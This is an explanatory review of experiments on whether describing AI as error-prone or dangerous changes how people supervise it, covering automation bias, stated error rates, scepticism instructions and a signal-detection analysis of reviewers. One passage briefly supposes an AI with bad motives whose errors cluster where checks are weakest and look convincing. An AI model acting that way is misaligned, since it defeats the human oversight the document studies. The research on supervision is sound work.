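# Does framing AI as dangerous change how users supervise it?

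## What framing and supervision mean, and how an effect would show

Many people now check AI systems as part of their work. A radiologist reads a scan that software has already scored, or a manager approves a report that a chatbot has drafted. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines this human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring what a system does and intervening when its output or its use creates a risk. Supervision, the plainer word, likewise means watching or checking an AI system and stepping in when it is wrong.

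Supervisors usually have expectations of a system before they use it. *Onboarding* is what users hear or see about the system beforehand, and *framing* is the choice of what to emphasize when presenting it. Benefit framing stresses accuracy, capability or convenience, while risk framing stresses errors, limits or harms. Danger framing is a stronger form of risk framing, in which users are told that the AI may cause serious harm or have bad motives.

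In experiments so far, some warnings have led people to follow wrong advice less often, and several have had no measurable effect. There is hardly any evidence on whether danger framing changes how well people supervise, because most experimenters have warned people about errors, and very few have warned them about harm or motives and then observed how they supervised.

### Four kinds of message

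Researchers use the word "warning" for at least four messages that give a supervisor different things to work with.

A *stated error rate* is how often a system is wrong, such as in 20 cases out of 100. A reviewer can use it to work out how many errors to expect, but not which outputs contain them. A *general disclaimer*, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", doesn't give a rate. Users also tend to see the same disclaimer at every visit, and may respond to it less as it is repeated.

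An *instruction to check* specifies an action, such as opening the cited source before approving a summary. It can change users' behaviour without changing their opinion of the AI.

A *claim about harm or motives* gives the supervisor a reason to look for a different pattern of failure. If a system merely makes mistakes, a long record of good answers on similar cases is somewhat reassuring. That record is worth less if the system has bad motives, because its errors may cluster where checks are weakest and look as convincing as its right answers. People may also struggle to relate such a claim to the answers they see. In the experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI assistants made false claims on the researchers' instructions. Even participants who learned to adjust how far they followed the assistants remained unsure whether the falsehoods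 came from malicious instruction or honest error.

Because of these differences, an experiment in which a disclaimer fails is weak evidence against an instruction to check, and almost no evidence about danger framing. Real onboarding material also often mixes these messages. If a training page contains an error rate, an instruction and a story about a past accident, and its readers then catch more errors, nobody can tell which part caused the improvement.

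It also matters whether the message contains new facts. Someone who learns that a system fails on a fifth of cases has good reason to behave differently. But if two groups receive the same facts in different words, any difference in their behavior comes from the emphasis.

### The mistakes that supervisors make

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from a language model. For one group, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six cases, and that group reasoned less accurately. Because all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, the trial cannot show whether the course reduced the errors'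 effect.

Acting on a wrong output is an *error of commission*. Sánchez takes the clearest estimate from Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists rate mammograms for suspicion of cancer while looking at ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings, so the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible but doesn't measure how large the effect is in an ordinary clinic.

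An *error of omission* is a failure to act on a problem because the system raised no alarm. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with AI support. The study is small, and its designers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors. Still, it suggests that a common kind of warning, to double-check everything the AI has marked, gives readers some protection against errors of commission but none against a tumour that the AI left unmarked.

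*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) defines complacency, following earlier work, as monitoring an automated system less often than some norm requires, so that performance suffers. The first experimental evidence came from a flight simulation described in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017). Participants who monitored the engine gauges themselves detected over 70% of failures. When automation monitored the gauges and participants also had to steer and manage fuel, they caught substantially fewer of the failures that the automation missed. This drop did not appear when supervising the automation was their only task. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, also reports that complacency occurs under multiple-task load, when manual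 tasks compete with the automated task for attention.

This origin makes complacency harder to cure with a warning, because the supervisor still has other work to do after reading it. Merritt and colleagues add that shifting attention away from a very reliable system may be rational, in which case calling someone "complacent" is partly a judgement about how much monitoring rare failures warrant. Vigilance, the ability to sustain attention for rare events, is a related difficulty, since people get worse at detecting infrequent signals the longer they are on task.

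### From stated trust to errors caught

An experimenter can look for the effect of a message in how much people say they trust the AI, where they direct their attention, whether they follow its advice, and how many errors they catch. Catching errors is the purpose of supervision, but it takes the most work to measure because someone has to know which outputs were wrong.

Stated trust is what people report on a questionnaire. Participants in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) rated on a seven-point scale whether they would trust a system to make similar judgements. Attention can be measured through eye movements, reading time or how often a person opens the underlying data. Following, which researchers usually call reliance, means acting on the system's output. Acting on wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting correct output is underreliance. To measure errors caught, *Critical or Compliant?*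 required participants to flag mistakes explicitly, and it measured their agreement with the system's verdict separately.

A warning can lower users' trust in an AI, lower trust can make them check its work more closely, and closer checking can expose its errors, but any of these steps can fail.

Merritt and colleagues point out that other duties can keep people from monitoring a system even when their trust in it is low. For example, a nurse with six patients may thoroughly distrust an alarm system but have no time to check it.

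People's stated trust in an assistant can also differ from how often they follow its advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. They had received feedback along the way, and their ratings suggest that they had noticed its errors. In conditions without feedback, ratings still partly tracked the advisor's quality, but reliance did not. A researcher who had used only the questionnaire would have concluded that people were suitably wary. High trust ratings can also mislead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) raises the case of a person who trusts a system highly because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice.

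People who pay more attention do not necessarily catch more errors. Merritt and colleagues cite two attempts to remove complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen. Both failed, which suggests that people can have a display in front of them while thinking about the manual task. Even a fully attentive person may not know enough to see what is wrong. According to Gaube and colleagues, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A warning does not directly improve any of these unless it describes what the errors look like. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) make the same point about tests of AI literacy: knowing that models hallucinate, or make things up, is useful, but it is a different skill from catching a hallucination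 in one's own work under time pressure.

A message can also lead users to catch more errors without changing how much they trust the AI. For example, an airline can catch more errors by requiring a second pilot to read back every setting, even if both pilots trust the autopilot as much as before.

Experimenters most easily misread the last link. If people follow an AI less after a warning, they may have become better at spotting its errors, or more suspicious of everything it produces, including the parts that are right. Telling these two explanations apart requires some arithmetic.

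### Separating discrimination from readiness to reject

Signal detection theory is a method from psychology for analysing yes-or-no judgements on uncertain evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to people who oversee AI. In this account, each output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some look fine, and some correct outputs look suspicious. The reviewer picks a level of suspicion, called the criterion, and rejects everything above it.

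Two observed rates are enough to describe the reviewer. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and F the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between a reviewer's average suspicion of wrong outputs and of right ones. It is zero if the reviewer cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is how far the reviewer's cut-off for rejecting an output lies above the midpoint between those two averages. If c is positive, the reviewer is reluctant to reject outputs, whether they are right or wrong. If it is negative, the reviewer rejects them readily.

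If 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who rejects half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones misses 10 errors and throws out 8 good outputs. This reviewer has H = 0.50 and F = 0.10, which gives d′ = 1.28 and c = 0.64.

A warning could make the reviewer more suspicious of every output but no better at telling good from bad. If it moves c to 0 while d′ stays at 1.28, H rises to 0.74 and F to 0.26. The reviewer then misses only about 5 errors, half as many as before, but rejects about 21 good outputs, so total mistakes rise from 18 to 26. A warning that improved discrimination, say by describing where the system tends to fail, might instead raise H to 0.74 and leave F at 0.10. That would raise d′ to 1.92 and reduce total mistakes to about 13.

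| Reviewer | H | F | Errors missed | Good outputs rejected | All mistakes | Cost if a missed error counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.50 | 0.10 | 10 | 8 | 18 | 108 |
| Warning moves only the criterion | 0.74 | 0.26 | 5 | 21 | 26 | 73 |
| Warning improves discrimination | 0.74 | 0.10 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 60 |

Both warnings catch the same number of errors. An experimenter who counted only those would judge them equally good.

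General suspicion can still be useful. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the first warning reduces total harm from 108 to about 73, even though the reviewer makes more mistakes. With these numbers, the warning is worthwhile when a missed error is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. Missing a tumour is easily that much worse if a wrong rejection only means a second look at the scan. Missing a clumsy sentence in a routine email probably isn't, if rejecting the email means rewriting all of it.

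*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the best cut-off, c, as ln β divided by d′, where β combines how common each kind of case is with how bad each kind of mistake is. For the reviewer above, right outputs outnumber wrong ones four to one. If both mistakes are equally bad, β is 4 and the best c is about 1.08, so the unwarned reviewer is already slightly too suspicious. If missing a bad output is ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, β falls to 0.4 and the best c is about −0.72. The reviewer should then reject about 42 good outputs to miss only 2 bad ones. Few organisations would tolerate that for long, which is a practical argument for improving discrimination.

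Whether a push towards suspicion helps therefore depends on where people start, and they do not all start out too trusting. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. In the terms above, H = 0.80 and F = 0.66, so d′ is only about 0.43 and c is about −0.63. (Berger and colleagues count following right advice as the hit, so the sign of c is reversed in their paper.) In one of the datasets, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Berger and colleagues conclude that simply taking more advice would have improved the results, so a warning to be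 sceptical would have pushed people in the wrong direction.

The criterion can also shift without a detectable change in overall accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, either alone or with one of four versions of an AI aid whose outputs were right 70% of the time. With the three versions that included a recommendation, participants needed less evidence to accept a theme, and their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. Participants who knew more about the task discriminated better but were no less prone to the shift. Benk and Miller varied the interface, not what people heard about the AI, and their c describes answers to the puzzle, not judgments of the AI. But a warning could easily shift the criterion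 in the same way, and a comparison of average scores would miss it.

An experiment about framing needs to assign people to messages at random and include a group that receives no warning, or a different one. It needs correct outputs as well as wrong ones, since a person who rejects everything gets a perfect H. It also needs enough wrong outputs to estimate H, because with only five per participant, one lucky catch changes that participant's H by 20 percentage points. But including many errors makes the experiment less realistic. Many deployed systems err far less often than the systems in these experiments, and people who see an error every few minutes have less need of a warning to remind them that errors happen.

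## Describing the same AI as 80% correct or 20% wrong

An onboarding page can describe the same AI as 80% correct or 20% wrong. If the second description led reviewers to catch more errors, an organisation could improve supervision by rewriting one sentence.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested the "80% correct" and "20% wrong" descriptions in a simulated clinic, along with a vaguer warning that gave no number. There was reason to expect an effect, because Levin and colleagues (1988) had found that people rated a medical treatment as more effective when it was described as having a 50% success rate rather than a 50% failure rate. Psychologists call this *attribute framing*.

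### A simulated clinic with a biased assistant

Participants imagined they were clinicians looking for an invented disease in pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells in one of six proportions, from 80% dark to 20% dark. Some participants learned that a majority of dark cells meant disease, and the others that a majority of light cells did. Before starting, everyone had to classify at least five of six practice samples correctly.

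Participants then classified 60 samples, each with a "positive" or "negative" label that supposedly came from an AI. The label was wrong on all ten samples with 40% dark cells and right on the other 50. Vicente and Matute call this AI biased because all its errors fall on one kind of case. They kept those ten samples out of the first ten trials so that participants wouldn't form a bad first impression of the AI.

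After the 60 samples, participants learned that the AI had been disconnected, and they classified 25 more alone. Five of these were of the kind that the AI had misjudged. Another five had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. This second phase follows up on *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), which found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it.

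### One number, worded two ways

The first experiment had 175 university students in three groups. All of them read that the AI offered recommendations to help doctors. One group also read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and the third received no figure. The true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers rounded.

With the AI switched on, the "20% wrong" group misclassified 13% of the samples that the AI misjudged, compared with 20% for the "80% correct" group and 29% for the uninformed group. One would expect this order if the wording mattered, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily be due to chance.

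To follow changes over time, Vicente and Matute split the ten misjudged samples into two blocks of five. In the second block, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group (p = .022, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the message had no effect). That was the only significant difference between groups in any block. The two wordings did not differ significantly from each other in the second block (p = .997). In their abstract, the researchers nevertheless stress that emphasising the risk of errors worked better than emphasising accuracy. That doesn't follow from the fact that only the "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the uninformed group.

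The figure of .997 also makes the two wordings look more alike than the data can show. It is high partly because the researchers corrected for making many comparisons. Without the correction, the same test statistic would give a p of about .42. The comparison between "80% correct" and no information also fell short of significance with the correction, but would give a p of about .015 without it. By that looser standard, both groups that received a number did better than the group that received none.

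The experiment was too small to settle whether the wording has an effect. Over the whole assisted phase, the difference was 7 percentage points in favour of "20% wrong", with a 95% confidence interval from about 19 points in favour to about 5 points against. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points would require roughly 310 people in each group, and these groups had 64 and 52.

People who received the error rate rejected more of the AI's wrong labels and hardly any more of its correct ones. On the samples that the AI labelled correctly, all three groups had error rates of 7% or less, whatever the proportion of cells. But the pictures were easy to classify. In earlier experiments with the same pictures, people working alone misclassified between 0% and 6% of samples, so a participant who distrusted a correct label could confirm it by looking at the picture. When the evidence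 is harder to read, the same distrust could cause people to reject good outputs.

### Knowing the error rate and following the AI anyway

At the end, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The uninformed group had followed the most wrong advice, but its average estimate, 22.3%, was closest to the true rate. The "20% wrong" group estimated 27.3% on average, and the "80% correct" group 35%.

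Knowing the error rate was not enough, because people still had to work out which outputs were wrong. The message may have helped by prompting them to look at each picture rather than by teaching them the rate. Vicente and Matute also suggest that people may follow an AI against their own judgement to avoid conflict, or to avoid blame if they contradict it and are wrong.

But group averages can hide which participants judged the AI's accuracy well. In the uninformed group, error rates on misjudged samples averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of 37 points. This suggests a minority followed the AI most of the time while many people hardly followed it at all. The accurate estimates may have come largely from the people who hardly followed it. In the third experiment, people who followed more of the wrong advice tended to think the AI was more accurate (a correlation of .37), which fits this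 reading. Participants also gave their estimates only after finishing both phases, so some may have realised what the AI had been doing too late to act on it.

### A general warning, and a group with no AI

In the second experiment, 198 people recruited online all read that AI recommendations can help to reduce human error. Half then read a caution that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased and make wrong recommendations. This time the AI misjudged samples with 60% dark cells. The warned group misclassified about 17% of these samples while the AI was on, against about 30% in the unwarned group, and the overall difference was significant (p = .005). More warned participants also reported noticing errors (93%, against 82%).

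The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but worked without AI throughout. Here the warning barely helped while the AI was on. Warned participants misclassified 32% of the samples the AI misjudged, and unwarned participants misclassified 35%. People without AI misclassified 4%.

| Experiment and group | People | Errors on misjudged samples, AI on | Errors on misjudged samples, AI off | Mistakes in all 60 samples of the first phase |
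|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% | 2.1 |
| 1: "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% | 2.6 |
| 1: no figure | 59 | 29% | 19% | 3.4 |
| 2: general warning | 100 | 17% | 14% | 2.5 |
| 2: no warning | 98 | 30% | 28% | 3.6 |
| 3: general warning | 81 | 32% | 15% | 3.8 |
| 3: no warning | 84 | 35% | 24% | 3.9 |
| 3: warning, never any AI | 78 | 4% (no AI) | 6% | 1.9 |

The last column sums the error rates for all six kinds of sample, and the rows for the second experiment average two versions of the task. In the third experiment, warned and unwarned participants made almost the same number of mistakes overall, about twice as many as people who never saw a recommendation. Switching the AI off would have helped them far more than the warning did. This is partly a result of the design, in which the AI was much worse at the task than the people it advised.

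Vicente and Matute put more weight on the phase after the AI was removed. In that phase of the third experiment, unwarned participants made significantly more errors than people who had never had AI help, while warned participants did not. The researchers conclude that the warning protected people from picking up the AI's bias. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other in that phase, so this conclusion has the same weakness as the one about "20% wrong" and "80% correct".

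A precision-weighted average of the second and third experiments gives a firmer estimate of the general warning's effect. The warning lowered errors on the misjudged samples by about 9 percentage points while the AI was on (95% interval roughly 1 to 16) and by about 12 points after the AI was turned off (95% interval roughly 5 to 18). A short warning probably reduces this kind of error, but many such errors remain.

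Informing people had less effect on how they classified the ambiguous samples, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the first two experiments, informed and uninformed people did not differ significantly in how often they classified these samples the way the AI would have. In the third, both groups that had worked with the AI leaned towards its bias more than the group that had not.

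The researchers also checked whether people accept some kinds of wrong advice more readily. In the first experiment, participants made more errors when the AI declared healthy tissue diseased than when it missed the disease, perhaps because a false alarm seemed less serious. The two later experiments did not confirm this difference.

### The same wording in other tasks

Vicente and Matute describe two earlier lines of work on this framing. Lacson and colleagues (2005) asked people to detect a signal letter among other letters with a diagnostic aid, and found that whether the aid was described as 80% correct or 20% incorrect influenced how people used it. Kim and Song (2020, 2023) compared "80% accuracy", "a 20% error rate" and no performance information. Both figures lowered trust in the AI and acceptance of its recommendations compared with no information, and their effects did not differ.

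Kim and Song's later experiment used the Desert Survival Problem, in which people choose the items most useful for surviving in a desert. Participants had nothing in front of them to check the AI's suggestions against, unlike people judging a picture of tissue. Their lower acceptance therefore shows that they became warier, but not that they became better at finding mistakes.

*Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that describing an automated system in terms of failure rather than success had no significant effect on whether people followed its recommendations, how fast they responded, how often they chose correctly, how much they trusted the system or how aware they felt of the situation. The experiment put 30 people in a driving simulator for 16 drives each. Before every drive, a screen described the system, for example as having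 "a relatively high chance" of success or "a relatively low chance" of failure. At an intersection, the system recommended braking or going straight, and the participant had seven seconds to choose.

Actual reliability did affect how often participants followed the system. They followed it every time when it was always right, 76% of the time when it was right in 75% of cases, and 52% of the time when it was right in half. They could match its reliability because they could see whether a pedestrian was about to cross, and they chose correctly on 98% of the drives. Since they could check the road themselves and had to answer each time, a description of the system gave them little extra information. The sample was also small, and the messages used words such as "relatively high" instead of percentages.

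In only one of these four tests did reversing the wording clearly change behaviour, the one by Lacson and colleagues. There is stronger evidence that people rely less on an AI when they receive a figure about its accuracy than when they receive none. Kim and Song found this with both wordings, and the results from the simulated clinic suggest the same.

### Why a figure can matter more than its wording

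Being told that an AI is 80% accurate is bad news to someone who expected 95%. An experiment on lie detection supports this explanation. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave people transcripts of a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one told the truth. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, saw an AI's guess, and could then keep their own or switch. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

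The researchers built the AI advisers from GPT-4's guesses about 132 transcripts. They chose transcripts so that the poor adviser was right 20% of the time, the middling one 40% and the good one 60%. Only some participants learned their adviser's accuracy.

With the poor adviser, participants who didn't know its accuracy were worse at finding the truth than they had been on their own. Those who knew its accuracy relied on it less and avoided that loss. With the good adviser, people improved by about as much whether or not they knew its accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants what they expected of the AI, and found that people relied too much on the weaker advisers because they expected better performance than those advisers delivered. The good adviser roughly met expectations, so people learned little from its accuracy figure.

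The effect of a figure therefore depends on the audience. The same "80% correct" could lower reliance among people who think AI is nearly infallible and raise it among people who think it is usually wrong. The experiment also supports only limited conclusions, since few organisations would deploy an adviser that does worse than chance. Users can ignore an AI if they are told it is right only 20% of the time, but if they are told it is right 95% of the time, they have the harder job of finding the other 5%.

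### Better AI and less checking

People who expect few errors also have less reason to look for them. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua set out this argument as a model and then tested it on professional recruiters.

In the model, a reviewer can either rely on the AI's signal or pay a cost, C, to find out the right answer for certain. C is measured as a share of the value of a correct decision. After seeing the signal, the reviewer assigns a probability, P, to the candidate being good, and checking is worthwhile only if P lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise AI pushes P towards 0 or 1, so the reviewer checks fewer candidates.

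Suppose a reviewer considers the effort of checking a recommendation as bad as a 15% chance of a wrong decision. If each recommendation has a 20% chance of being wrong, the reviewer always checks and always decides correctly. If the chance of error is only 10%, the reviewer stops checking and is wrong 10% of the time, so the better AI leads to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua also shows that, in the model, people who underestimate the AI make more accurate decisions because they check when others would not. Risk framing would then help even if it exaggerated the danger of errors.

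All of this assumes that checking reveals the truth. That was nearly true in the simulated clinic, but it is much less true of hiring, as the recruiters' results show.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, judging only the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so each had a correct answer. Each recruiter worked with an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75%, a perfect one, or none. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy, described the 85% system as performing "very well" and the 75% system as performing "well", and mentioned that both made mistakes on close calls. The recruiters assessed four applications alone and eight in practice rounds with the AI, all with feedback, then assessed the remaining 32 without feedback.

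Recruiters followed the 85% system about 74% of the time and the 75% system about 53% of the time. Recruiters with no AI took about 20 seconds on each application, and those with the 75% system took around ten seconds longer. Those with the 75% system also did somewhat better than those with the 85% system on a ten-point score that combined correctness with confidence (p ≈ .05).

The difference almost disappears when decisions are scored simply as right or wrong. Recruiters with no AI were right 72% of the time, those with the 85% system about 74%, and those with the 75% system about 75%. The gap between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance (p of about .5). The result has become known in a stronger form. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality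 AI "or no AI at all". Dell'Acqua's estimates do not support the last part, since recruiters with the 85% system did slightly better than those with none.

It is also unclear whether these recruiters needed to be more suspicious. If they had always followed the 85% accurate AI, they would have been right about 85% of the time, about 11 points more often than they were. They lost accuracy by overruling the AI when it was right. With the perfect AI, more experienced recruiters did worse than less experienced ones, apparently because they were more inclined to trust their own judgement.

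The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the description from the effect of the system itself. Recruiters who read that their AI was right 75% of the time did have a weaker AI, and had seen it fail in practice. They may have responded to the words, to the failures or to both.

### Praise without a number

Product descriptions often call an AI capable without saying how accurate it is. Two studies from 2025 examined such descriptions, and reliance did not simply rise with praise and fall with criticism.

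In *The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance*, Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik (2025) asked 592 people to make decisions, with an AI's help, about electricity tariffs whose prices change over time. The researchers described the AI's autonomy and ability to learn in either positive or negative terms, keeping the facts the same. A positive description of learning raised trust, which in turn raised reliance. A positive description of autonomy reduced reliance, and trust did not account for that effect. Praising an AI's autonomy may remind people that they are handing over control.

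The other study compared describing an AI as highly competent with describing it neutrally. *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025) reports that University at Buffalo researchers gave more than 300 working adults workplace scenarios, then told each participant that the AI had made no errors, minor errors or major errors. The competent description increased trust and willingness to rely on the AI, and it made people more forgiving of minor errors. After a major error, trust fell sharply under both descriptions. Because participants read about the errors instead of having to find them, the study measures how people react to a known failure and cannot show whether praising an AI makes people less likely to notice its errors.

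A description unrelated to accuracy can also change how much people rely on an AI. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people who saw a description of the values behind a writing assistant relied on it 20.1% less on average than people who saw no description. The effect varied by country, and some versions of the description led participants in the United States to accept suggestions more often. Writing suggestions are seldom clearly right or wrong, so lower reliance doesn't show that people supervised the AI better or worse.

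### When stated accuracy meets observed accuracy

Users who keep working with an AI can see for themselves how often it is right. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) summarises earlier research in which both the accuracy that people read about and the accuracy that they observed substantially influenced their trust, while the confidence score attached to each prediction had very little influence. In another study it summarises, trust tended to grow over a series of decisions when a system was right at least 70% of the time, and to fall when it was right less often.

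People can learn from experience only if they can tell when the AI was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, reliance tracked the assistant's quality only when participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, an assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%. With feedback, reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors.

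A stated error rate is most useful where feedback is late or missing. In the simulated clinic, participants could spot the AI's errors by eye but weren't told whether they were right, and the AI's first ten labels were all correct. The uninformed group made significantly more errors in the second block of samples the AI mislabeled than in the first, while the "20% wrong" group's errors stayed about level. Vicente and Matute take this to mean that uninformed people increasingly followed the AI, while informed people remained cautious. If so, the stated error rate helped mainly by keeping people from becoming careless after a run of correct labels.

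Experience can also change what people expect of an AI without changing how they use it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied whether an AI tool made its errors on easier or harder tasks. The study found evidence that this affected how well participants expected the tool to perform, but found no significant effect on how much they relied on it.

A message can also outweigh experience that contradicts it. Vicente and Matute cite Gaba and colleagues (2024), who gave people an explicit warning about bias alongside a model that was fair. People became less likely to trust the model, even though its demonstrated performance gave them no reason for concern. A mistaken warning may be slow to wear off, because someone who avoids an AI sees few of its correct answers. An inflated accuracy claim can also last, because people who believe it check less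 and so find fewer of the errors that would contradict it.

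## Instructing people to be sceptical, and priming radiologists for or against AI

An organisation could tell users outright to be sceptical, or try to shape their attitude to AI before they start work, rather than give them an accuracy figure and leave them to decide what to do about it. Researchers have tested the instruction on students and online volunteers, and have tried to shape the attitudes of radiologists. Neither approach clearly helped people resist wrong advice. The messages were about errors and limitations, so the studies provide little evidence about the effects of framing AI as dangerous.

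### An instruction to stay sceptical

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested an instruction to be sceptical in four experiments at Paderborn University in Germany. They ran two tasks, each in a laboratory and online, with 61 students in the laboratory and 70 people online. In one task, participants sorted unfamiliar geometric shapes into two types based on colour, curvature and proportions, and had to work out the rules from examples. In the other task, they judged whether pictures of faces and everyday objects were real photographs or AI-generated.

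Everyone classified 216 images alone in the first session and 216 with advice in the second. The advice supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had made it up so that they could control how often it was wrong. For the first three blocks of 24 images, each piece of advice had a 90% chance of being right. The chance fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three blocks, then returned to 90% for the last three. A typical participant therefore received about 43 wrong suggestions, 29 of them in the middle three blocks.

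Before the second session, participants were randomly given one of two instructions. Those given the neutral version were told that the AI had done very well in a validation test, that some errors might still occur, and that they should use its advice. The sceptical version gave the same information in a different order and added that the AI's errors could be very obvious to humans, and that intuition was a useful guide even to the less obvious ones. It asked participants to use the advice but remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The three best performers won a bonus, which gave participants some reason to be accurate.

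The "neutral" and "sceptical" instructions differ less than their labels suggest. Both told participants that the AI was good, that it made errors and that they should use it. The experiments therefore show how an added call for caution affects people who already know that the AI makes errors.

Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′. In their analysis it describes how well people told the two kinds of image apart, whereas the d′ of a supervisor describes how well they tell wrong outputs from right ones. Participants averaged 0.95 when working alone and 1.83 with the AI. With advice, the two groups performed almost identically in every phase:

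| Phase | Chance that the advice was right | d′, neutral instruction (95% interval) | d′, sceptical instruction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the errors | 90% | 2.0 (1.8 to 2.3) | 2.0 (1.8 to 2.2) |
| During the errors | 75%, 60%, then 45% | 1.3 (1.1 to 1.6) | 1.4 (1.2 to 1.6) |
| After the errors | 90% | 2.0 (1.7 to 2.2) | 2.0 (1.7 to 2.2) |

Neither group did better in the last phase than in the first, although the researchers had expected a run of bad advice to teach people to spot errors.

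Peters and Scharlau write in their abstract that the instruction worsened performance. They base this on how much each person improved between the sessions. The AI's advice raised d′ by 0.89 in the neutral group and by 0.85 in the sceptical group, with overlapping intervals. When they analysed right and wrong advice separately, they found that the sceptical group gained about 0.13 less from right advice, with an interval that excluded zero. The sceptical group also lost about 0.07 less from wrong advice, but that difference could easily be zero. Because right advice was four times as common as wrong advice, the slightly smaller gain from right advice outweighed the uncertain benefit of losing less from wrong advice.

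However, the four experiments gave mixed results, which are better described as no effect than as worse performance by the sceptical group. That group did better in the laboratory version of the shapes task and worse in the online version, while the picture task showed little difference in either setting.

The published counts of accepted and rejected advice support that reading, and they also show how ready people were to reject the AI's advice. The researchers' own model includes a criterion, but it measures a tendency to judge images one way, such as calling them fake. The table below treats participants as supervisors who accept or reject each piece of advice.

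| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected (H) | 54.0% | 55.8% |
| Right advice rejected (F) | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| Telling wrong advice from right (d′) | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Readiness to reject (c; lower means readier) | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Images classified correctly | 79.4% | 79.2% |

These figures pool everyone's decisions, which hides differences between people. Still, the instruction clearly did not make participants into sceptics. They rejected slightly more advice, whether it was right or wrong, and c changed by about a fifteenth as much as in the earlier example of a warning that moves only the criterion. The researchers' comparison of acceptance rates favoured "no difference" by about 14 to 1. That ratio somewhat overstates the evidence, because the comparison treated many decisions by the same person as independent. In a summary by TRR 318, the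 research programme behind the study, Peters says that "our instruction had hardly any impact on the use of advice".

### Trust fell and did not recover

Participants rated their trust in the advice and their distrust of it five times during the second session. The ratings hardly changed after the first bad block, when the AI was right about 75% of the time. By the end of the third bad block, trust had fallen and distrust had risen. (The abstract reverses these directions.) Neither rating recovered once the advice was good again.

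Participants' behaviour did recover by the last phase, when they performed as well as at the start and reported using the advice about as much. They were right to use it that much, since the AI was again correct 90% of the time.

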